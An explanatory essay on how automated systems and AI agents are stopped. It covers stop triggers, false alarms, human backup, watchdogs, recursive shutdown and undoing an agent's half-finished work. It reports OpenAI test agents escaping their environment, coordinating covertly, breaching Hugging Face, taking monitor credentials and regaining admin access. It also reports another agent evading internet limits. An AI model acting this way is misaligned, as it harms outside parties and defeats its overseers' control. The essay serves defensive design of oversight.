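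Some evidence also points to a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the circuit breaker's threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Both papers draw on only a few unusual days.

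A different trigger might weaken the magnet effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of a fixed price.

People who share a limit on AI agents could behave like the optimistic investors. If a company pauses all its agents once they have spent the month's budget, a team that sees the total approaching the limit has a reason to start its jobs early, which would make the company reach the limit sooner. Separate budgets for each team would remove most of that incentive. This is an inference from markets, though, and AI agents may rarely have limits that so many people watch so closely.

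### An alarm that people switched off

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The airport had a system that warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had switched it off for almost the whole area it covered because it produced too many false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that with the system working, the controller would have received a warning about a minute before the crash, and it listed the decision to switch the system off among the contributing causes.

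The false alarms did not injure anyone, but they led people to remove the protection, and a missed trigger later caused harm. Uber likewise suppressed emergency braking in its test cars, partly to avoid needless stops, and many Claude Code users have turned off permission checks.

A trigger's miss rate in a test can be a misleading measure of how well it protects people, because users may disable a trigger that annoys them. Suppose one monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions, but a quarter of its users get annoyed and disable it. It protects against about 71% of dangerous actions overall. A monitor that catches only 85%, but that only 5% of users disable, protects against about 81%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that both groups of users face the same dangers. Vendors could provide real figures by publishing how many customers switch a monitor off, alongside its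 error rates.

### Who may order a stop?

A stop can also be needless because the wrong person asked for it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts AI agents with escalators, which anyone may stop by pressing a red button. A prank or a mistake can then throw riders off balance. But restricting access has drawbacks too, and even when anyone may press the button, people may not do it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

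Somebody can pretend to have authority over an AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat service and control of a computer, and let other researchers interact with them for two weeks. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner and carried out instructions that only the owner should have been able to give. An agent that can make this mistake could also obey a stranger's order to stop, so a competitor or vandal could shut down a company's work by asking.

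The agent should therefore not judge whether a person has authority by its impression of them in a conversation. A separate system should check the person's identity with a credential that others can't copy, and check whether that person may give this particular order. It should also keep a record, so that the real owner can restart the agent and find out who stopped it.

These checks can also block someone who has the right to intervene. San Francisco's firefighters may have to reach Waymo before they can take control of a car that is in their way. During the power cut, one member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on the hotline, mostly on hold. California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

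A company could handle this conflict by requiring less proof for milder interventions. For example, it could let any employee pause an agent for ten minutes if the pause loses no work, but require the owner's credential to end the session or delete the agent's memory. Repeated pauses would still need a limit, since somebody could use them to keep the agent stopped indefinitely.

Failing to stop a system seems to be a bigger problem than stopping one needlessly in the incidents Perez studied. He had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. However, a collection of harmful incidents will contain few cases in which someone stopped a harmless system, so it can't show how common needless stops are.

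### Waiting until the last safe moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height or pass out in a hard turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls to prevent this. A false trigger could be disastrous, since pilots often fly low and fast on purpose.

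The computer repeatedly uses the aircraft's position, speed and direction to calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It then adds a safety margin and compares this escape path with a stored map of the terrain. Auto GCAS does nothing while the path clears the ground, however steep the dive. When the path is about to touch the ground, Auto GCAS performs the manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot, who can also override it.

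The developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because a pilot who doesn't trust the system can turn it off, and it then can't prevent any. In tests, pilots considered an automatic pull-up a nuisance if they still had more than about a second and a half to act themselves. Auto GCAS therefore waits until less time than that remains. By then an attentive pilot has normally begun to pull up, which changes the aircraft's path and removes the need to intervene.

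Waiting is risky, because an error in the map or in the measured position can use up the little margin that remains. The record so far suggests that the risk is worth taking. By the early 2020s, the system had been credited with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. In one case in 2016, a student passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft pulled itself up while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover. These counts are more convincing than a count of commands that a classifier has blocked, because the flight data show that the aircraft was seconds from the ground. The counts do not include crashes that the system failed to prevent.

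### Could an AI agent's monitor wait as long?

Auto GCAS depends above all on a precise model of the hazard. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the laws of motion determine where an aircraft can go in the next few seconds. An agent's monitor seldom has a model this precise. The command in the PocketOS accident didn't show what it would delete, and SafetyDrift's predictions of violations mostly reflect the type of task.

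A pilot's intentions are also easier to guess than a user's. Practically no pilot wants to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS needs to calculate only the aircraft's path. Users sometimes do want to delete a database, and the same command can be an accident one day and routine maintenance the next. The pull-up is also brief and thoroughly tested, whereas a pause can interrupt an agent halfway through a transfer. Finally, an attacker would look for gaps in what an AI trigger detects, a problem Auto GCAS doesn't have with terrain.

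The timing rule applies better to single commands. The last safe moment to stop a deletion is just before the storage system carries it out. A check at that point doesn't cover plans the agent considered and dropped, so it has fewer chances to fire needlessly. A delay such as Railway's 48 hours moves the last safe moment to two days after the command, leaving time to find out what the user wanted.

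For some hazards, a company can also write down a model nearly as exact as the terrain map, by listing the volumes that hold live customer data or setting a limit on what an agent may spend. A monitor can then wait until the agent is about to act on a listed volume or exceed the limit and still be right almost every time, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date. For a vaguer hazard, such as an agent gradually departing from what its user wants, nobody can calculate the last safe moment. The monitor has to act earlier and on weaker evidence, so its first response should be mild, such as a question to the user or a short pause.

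## What happens when a trigger is blocked or the stop does not reach the system?

An automatic stop can fail at any point from sensor to actuator. The hazard may go undetected, someone may have switched off the trigger, or the actuator may stick. Even a stop that works may not halt everything the system has started.

When the automatic stop fails, companies usually rely on a person to step in. This worked at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey but not for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, and the reasons also apply to AI agents.

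### Uber's suppressed brakes

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 had two systems that could have braked in an emergency, but neither did so in time, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report. Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

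Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her, between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each change discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay at that point, called "action suppression", because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software withheld hard braking while it checked the hazard, and the car travelled about 19 metres.

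By the end of the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gently in that situation. So the operator got no warning during the delay that the software had detected a hazard and was holding back the brakes.

The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber's aim of reducing false triggers was reasonable, but its method relied on the operator to handle the emergency without alerting her to it. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

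### Salem's stuck breakers

On 25 February 1983, the Unit 1 reactor at the Salem nuclear plant was starting up at 12% of full power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled two circuit breakers to open, but neither did. Opening either one would have cut the power holding up the control rods, letting them drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and shut it down by hand about half a minute later.

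The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report on the event, *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Power Plant* (1983), traces the failure to the part that opens each breaker when the voltage drops. Engineers had chosen this design so that a loss of power would stop the reactor. The design did not protect against the part sticking after poor maintenance, which happened in both breakers.

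The manual switch worked because it also activated a second device in each breaker, which wasn't connected to the automatic signal. The Commission later required plants with such breakers to connect the automatic signal to that device as well.

The automatic stop had already failed three days earlier. An operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment, so the reactor stopped and nobody noticed that the automatic signal had done nothing. A manual shutdown can hide a failed automatic one unless somebody checks afterwards which of the two worked.

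The operators at Salem had instruments that showed the problem, training for it, half a minute to act at low power, and a switch that opened the breakers through a separate mechanism, while Uber's operator had only a fifth of a second. Two cases can't establish how often human backup works, but they suggest checking whether the person can see the problem, is trained for it, has time to act, and has a stop that works independently of the automatic one. For example, if an engineer's stop button for an AI agent uses the same access token as the automatic stop, an expired token disables both.

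### When the monitor itself fails

Fail-open and fail-closed designs both have drawbacks when the monitor stops working. Suppose a company runs 200 agents around the clock and their monitor is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A fail-open design would let the agents run unmonitored for those 44 hours, while a fail-closed design would stop them and lose about 8,800 agent-hours of work. The company could reduce both the risk and the lost work by letting agents read files during an outage but not delete anything.

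A surge of activity by the agents could also crash the monitor just when they most need watching. Someone could also crash it on purpose, either to get a dangerous command past a fail-open monitor or to halt a company that uses a fail-closed one.

A fail-closed design works only if something detects the failure. A common choice is a watchdog timer, which stops the system unless it receives a regular signal, or heartbeat. Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. A watchdog that reacts to a single missing heartbeat would stop the agent needlessly about 86 times a day. One that waits for three missing in a row would do so about once every four months, though probably more often in practice, because real networks tend to lose several messages together. The longer wait would also leave the agent unmonitored for up to 30 seconds after a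 real crash, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

A heartbeat also proves little if the part of the monitor that sends it still works after another part has failed. For example, a monitor might keep sending heartbeats after its log feed stops, and find nothing wrong because it has no logs to check. It would be safer to send a heartbeat only after the monitor has correctly flagged a harmless decoy command.

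If an agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews them, the company can stop the agent by refusing the next renewal. This also stops copies of the agent that nobody knew about, as long as they need the same renewal. However, the agent keeps its access until its current permissions expire, which takes half an hour on average if permissions last an hour. Shorter permissions reduce the wait but make every agent more dependent on the renewal service. With ten-minute permissions, an outage of that service would stop all the agents within ten minutes, some of them halfway through a job. Expiry also fails if an agent can issue itself new credentials, as some of OpenAI's agents could in July 2026.

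### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the nonprofit and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

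OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. The table combines the two accounts of who noticed what and who acted. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had brought down an internal server | Staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
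| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intruders | Hugging Face cut their access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use | OpenAI shut it down |

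Software raised OpenAI's main alerts, but people made the decisions to stop. The first alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the sensor and the trigger worked, and the failure came when staff had to decide whether to stop. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed harmless once it was traced to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

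Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing where it came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits much of the detection and analysis to its own AI. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week later. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It made the link after the alert of 19 July, when its staff found the credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

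#### Five and a half hours

The agents kept working while OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which might have let an agent interfere with the tool. By 17:37, when staff began to stop the runs, the agents had also gained much deeper access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

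OpenAI's monitors now read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default when responders are in doubt. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the 19 July alert had qualified as severe, and the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the new rule would have led to a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

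The rule still depends on somebody responding to the alert, so OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody does. This would work like a watchdog timer. False alarms will then stop more research, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the new monitors.

OpenAI also claims that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, knowing what to look for. METR's investigators can't confirm it, because their remit didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation were.

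#### The incident of 20 September

Two months later, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September, it had also decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) instead links the wider pause to events over the summer. Whichever events led to the wider pause, the first stop covered only one run, and OpenAI decided separately to pause the others.

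### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. But even an agent that stops immediately when told to can leave many processes running.

| What may continue | Why | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents, which the agent started to do parts of its job | They run as separate processes, sometimes on other machines | Passing the stop on to every agent that it started |
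| Credentials | A copied token works for anyone who has it | Revoking the token or letting it expire |
| Queued jobs | A scheduler runs them at the set time whether or not the agent still exists | Cancelling them in the scheduler |
| Scripts | Ordinary programs don't need the AI model once they have started | Ending every process in the sandbox and cutting its network access |
| Requests to other companies | The recipient's systems process them | Asking the recipient to cancel, if there is still time |

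An opinion piece in Gulf News gives payments as an example of the last row. Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. Until it does, a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over.

OpenAI's agents left several of these things behind. METR found that some agents had set up automatic "trip-wires", which sent information about the test's scoring to the message board after the agents that made them had stopped running. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI deleted one administrator account more than seven hours after it began stopping the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that the agents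 had used for messages. All workloads using the model's family had supposedly shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI found the last one six days later.

Stopping the agents that coordinate an attack can still help, even if others keep running. At about the start of 12 July, many of the runs ended for reasons METR doesn't know, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though METR thinks this was partly because the attack had yielded nothing useful about the scoring. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off the next day.

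#### Recursive shutdown

A recursive shutdown passes the stop from an agent to its sub-agents, then to their sub-agents, and so on. If every agent starts three others for four levels, stopping only the first leaves 120 running. Even if each order has a 99% chance of arriving and failures are independent, all 120 stop only about 30% of the time. Requiring each sub-agent's process to confirm that it has stopped, and repeating any unconfirmed order once, raises this to about 99%.

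When stopping agents, the system should first prevent them from starting new ones, because otherwise a sub-agent could start another while the stop is still spreading. It also needs a record of which agent started which, kept where the agents can't change it.

In July, a record linking parent agents to their sub-agents would not have connected the agents, because OpenAI had launched them separately and they had found one another through the message board. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt every run of a given test, type of agent or type of work. These tools would have reached the agents even without a recorded connection between them.

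A company can't directly stop agents it doesn't run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet with nobody in charge. One organisation can stop every agent by itself only in the first setting. In the other two, it can stop its own agents and withdraw the access it has granted, but it has to ask the other organisations to do the same. Expiring permissions help because they limit how long another company's agent can keep using that access if the request goes unanswered.

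A stop can also shut off more than intended if the company lacks a more precise one. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until 1 July. People may hesitate to use a stop that does this much damage, so tools that halt only one test or one type of agent could also make them quicker to act.

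### Guidance and drills

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the Centre wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and cut the connection between agents and the AI model.

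Stopping an agent requires cutting off both its model and its network connection. An agent can't choose its next step without the model, but a script that it has already started keeps running. Cutting the network connection prevents that script from reaching other systems, though it can still delete local files. Neither cut cancels a job that another company has already accepted.

Other parts of the advice would make a stop faster or more complete. The Centre recommends short-lived credentials and a separate identity for each agent, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. It suggests running the first experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that identify the owner. Hugging Face might then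 have known whom to call on 13 July, although agents that send their traffic through other people's systems would be harder to trace.

A company can test whether its stop works with a drill. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The drill has to include agents that work together, because testing one agent would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents did as a group.

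The company could base a drill on the table of things that may continue. Before the drill, a test agent would start a sub-agent, copy a dummy token, queue a harmless job for the next hour and launch a script. Afterwards, staff would count how many of these were still active and record how long it took to end them. They should test the automatic and manual stops on separate occasions, because at Salem the manual stop concealed the failure of the automatic one.

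The Newswire piece argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. Drills can't provide that certainty. A stop that fails 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, an organisation would need about 300 drills without a failure, and the drills would have to resemble real emergencies. Automated drills in a test environment make that number feasible for software. They are less informative about staff, because drills repeated that often would no longer surprise them.

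### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 harmful incidents, the broadest figure so far. He started with about 1,400 reports and set his coding rules in advance. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents independently.

In some of the 80% of incidents, there may have been nothing left to stop by the time anyone knew of the harm, so a better stop button might not have helped. Perez therefore looked separately at incidents in which a stop had been possible. When the harm was informational, economic or societal, the main gap was the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical means.

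The method limits how reliable these figures are. A report may describe the harm but omit that someone later switched the system off, which would make stops look rarer than they are. If someone stopped a system early enough to prevent harm, the event may never become an incident. Using models from two companies guards against the quirks of either one, but both read the same reports and could make the same mistakes. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is even harder because it requires technical details that a short report may not contain.

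The result for AI agents nevertheless partly fits the July incident. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the test on 27 June but didn't use it. When they did decide to stop, they had no tool that could quickly halt every affected run. OpenAI is still building one.

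## Is a stopped system safe?

Even a stop that reaches every part of a system can leave it in a dangerous condition. If a driverless car stops on a railway crossing, its passengers would have been safer if it had kept going. Engineers therefore look for a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm to itself, its users or others. A desk fan reaches a safe state as soon as it loses power, but many machines don't, and neither does an agent stopped halfway through paying a company's bills.

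### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which the robot maker lists in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without control.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop, using power to brake it, and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

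Cutting the power first can be the worse way to stop a heavy spinning drum. Without power, the drum may coast for a minute, whereas its motor could have braked it in seconds. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of a machine's zone of operation while the machine coasts down.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. *Stop Category*, from wenglor, rules out category 2 in dangerous situations, presumably because it leaves the power on and the machine can start moving again.

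Cutting all the power to a chemical plant can cause an accident. Suppose two chemicals give off heat as they react in a tank. Without power, the cooling pump and the stirrer stop, but the chemicals keep reacting. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. If this one does, and the mixture at first warms by 1°C a minute, it will warm by 10°C in about seven minutes and by another 40°C in less than seven more.

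An ordered shutdown closes the feed valves first, so no more chemicals enter. It keeps the cooling and stirring going until the reaction has died down, then lowers the pressure, and switches off the pumps last. Designers also plan for a power failure, such as by using a feed valve that springs shut and a cooling valve that springs open.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used them to reconstruct the events independently.

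A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The car's software had been tracking her as a pedestrian, but after that impact it recognised her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead and began to brake a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detected a collision but placed it on the side of the car |
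| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moved off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected a mismatch in how far the wheels had turned and ordered a stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

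The software used its tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the milder response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

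The software's failure to recognise the woman as a person made no difference at this point, because it treated any object it hit as a person unless the object was a motor vehicle or similarly large. Exponent also found no broken hardware and no software fault. A check for malfunctions triggered the second stop, not detection of a person under the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

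Cruise had automated the decision to brake, which was right but late. It had also automated the decisions about whether the car had stopped in an acceptable place and whether it could safely move again. The software made both in a twentieth of a second, treating its estimate of the woman's location as correct. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

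Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case, five seconds would have been enough for them to connect, though they also needed time to understand a slightly delayed video. He suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have led to a design that didn't wait. He has no direct evidence of this, but waiting can cause harm too. Waymo cars that waited for remote staff during San Francisco's power cut blocked an ambulance. Waiting is easier to justify after a collision than at a dark traffic light, because moving may injure someone the car can't detect.

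The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

### When a driver does not answer

Some cars can drive themselves on motorways but still need a person to take over at times. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets rules for such cars, including what happens when the driver doesn't respond. UNECE later amended the regulation to allow higher speeds and lane changes. The amended version sets out this sequence:

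1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. It may slow down but normally doesn't stop.
2. After 4 seconds at most, the car makes the warning more insistent, for example by adding a vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. A severe failure allows it to begin immediately.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. It stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes, in a safer place.
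5. The system switches itself off. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the engine.

At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down during the request covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. A driver who was reading therefore has about 19 seconds to take control before the car stops.

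A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. The amended regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre, which may let the car reach the hard shoulder.

When the car may move again depends on why it stopped. After emergency braking for an obstacle, it may drive off by itself, since its sensors can check that the obstacle has gone. After a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a person has to act before it can move. The regulation's original 2021 text also requires a car to come to a standstill after a detectable collision. The regulation didn't cover Cruise's taxis, and that requirement alone would not have prevented the dragging, because the Cruise car did come to a standstill before it moved off. Rules also need to cover what happens after the stop, and an ISO standard on minimal-risk manoeuvres (2024) covers both keeping the vehicle stationary and resuming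 operation.

### An agent stopped halfway through a payment run

Suppose an agent is paying 400 invoices of $2,000 each. For each one, it sends an instruction to the bank, waits for confirmation, marks the invoice as paid and emails the supplier. It has locked the company's ledger so nobody else can change it. A monitor ends the agent's process just after the agent sends the instruction for payment 217, and also stops any sub-agents.

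| Part of the job | Condition after the stop | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1 to 216 | The bank has paid them | Ask for a refund or a credit if a payment was wrong |
| Invoice 217 | The bank has the instruction, but the ledger shows the invoice as unpaid | Ask the bank what happened before doing anything else |
| Invoices 218 to 400 | The agent has sent nothing | Pay them later, perhaps with late fees |
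| Emails to suppliers | The suppliers have received them | Send corrections |
| Ledger | Possibly still locked | Settle invoice 217, then release the lock |

A refund is a compensating action, one that offsets an earlier action without erasing it. It may involve a fee, and the supplier may refuse it.

Payments like number 217 are common. If an agent takes three seconds per invoice and spends one of them waiting for the bank, a third of stops at random moments will leave a payment in doubt. A company that stops 30 such agents at once should expect about ten such payments.

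A careless restart can do more damage than the stop. Agents often save their progress at checkpoints so they can continue after a crash. If this agent saves every 50 payments, its last checkpoint was at 200, and restarting from there would repeat 17 payments worth $34,000. The usual protection is to give each payment instruction an identifier that stays the same when the agent sends it again. A bank that supports this will recognise the repeat and not pay twice.

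Stopping an agent partway through a database move can leave a partial copy that is hard to undo. Suppose an agent is copying a million bookings to a new database in batches of 10,000, and each batch is a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent's process ends, the database discards the unfinished batch and releases its locks, but keeps the finished batches. Staff can delete those and start again until customers begin changing bookings in the new database. After that, deleting the copies would lose the customers' changes, so finishing the move may be safer than reversing it.

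### Research on undoing an agent's work

Researchers have begun to apply database methods to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole job as one transaction. The job becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses the job's effects or compensates for them.

Many designs build on the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM (2025) generates the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS (2026) records actions, and a separate undo agent can reverse them. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each group of actions.

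*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for a compensating action. If the model makes up an input, the action could cancel the wrong payment. RAC reduces this risk by working from a log of what the agent did, but it can't undo an irreversible action.

*Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects until it has checked the whole transaction, which avoids some of the need to compensate for them later. In the payment run, it would prepare all 400 instructions and send none until the check was complete. A stop before then would leave nothing to refund. But an agent sometimes needs the result of one external action to choose the next, and then the system can't hold the first one back. Cordon guarantees a true rollback only for local data that it can restore.

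Some actions need a decision before the agent starts them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those that can't be compensated for at all. It also warns that agents working at the same time can complicate a rollback. For example, if one agent records a delivery and another sells the goods, cancelling the delivery record leaves a customer with an order that nobody can fill.

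There is little evidence that these methods work in practice. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism. None measured how well a system could undo the effects of an agent's tools after the permission to use them had lapsed, which is the situation after an intervention removes an agent's permissions. Suitable tests are scarce too. One benchmark couldn't be used to study side effects in the RAC research because its tasks only read data. A company could run its own test by stopping an agent at every step of a dummy payment run and comparing the ledger with the bank's records each time.

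### Choosing how much to stop

| Intervention | What it stops | What it leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | That action | The agent and all its permissions | The agent tries another route, or skips a step that later steps depend on |
| Remove permissions | Every action that needs them | The running process and half-finished work | The agent can no longer finish or undo what it started |
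| Pause with state preserved | The agent's next step | Its memory, permissions and locks | Other programs wait for the locks, and the agent resumes with outdated information |
| End the process | The agent itself | Effects on other systems | Any record that existed only in the agent's memory disappears |

Ending the process resembles a category 0 stop, and pausing it resembles a category 2 stop. A category 1 stop would let the payment agent finish payment 217 and update the ledger before ending. This suits an agent that has only reached its budget, but an agent that may be stealing money could use the extra time to steal more.

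In that case, the company could stop the agent at once and have an ordinary program clean up. This program would need permission to look up payments and release locks, but not to send money. Staff would have to authorise any refund separately. *Agent libOS* (2026) also treats a compensating action as a new operation that needs its own authorisation.

Whichever intervention the company chooses, it should store the log where the agent can't change it. Without a log, staff can't tell payment 217 from payment 218.

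### Before a restart

Gulf News advises businesses to agree before an incident who may approve a restart. For the payment agent, that person should have answers to four questions:

- Why did the trigger fire, and has someone fixed the cause or established that it was a false trigger?
- Do the company's records match those of the bank and every other system the agent used?
- Which locks, scheduled jobs and one-time approvals remain from before the stop?
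- Does the agent still need all the permissions it had?

Software can restart a stopped agent before anyone has reviewed the stop. Many servers run a supervisor program that replaces any process that ends unexpectedly. If a monitor ends an agent's process without telling the supervisor, a new copy may start within seconds and continue from the last checkpoint.

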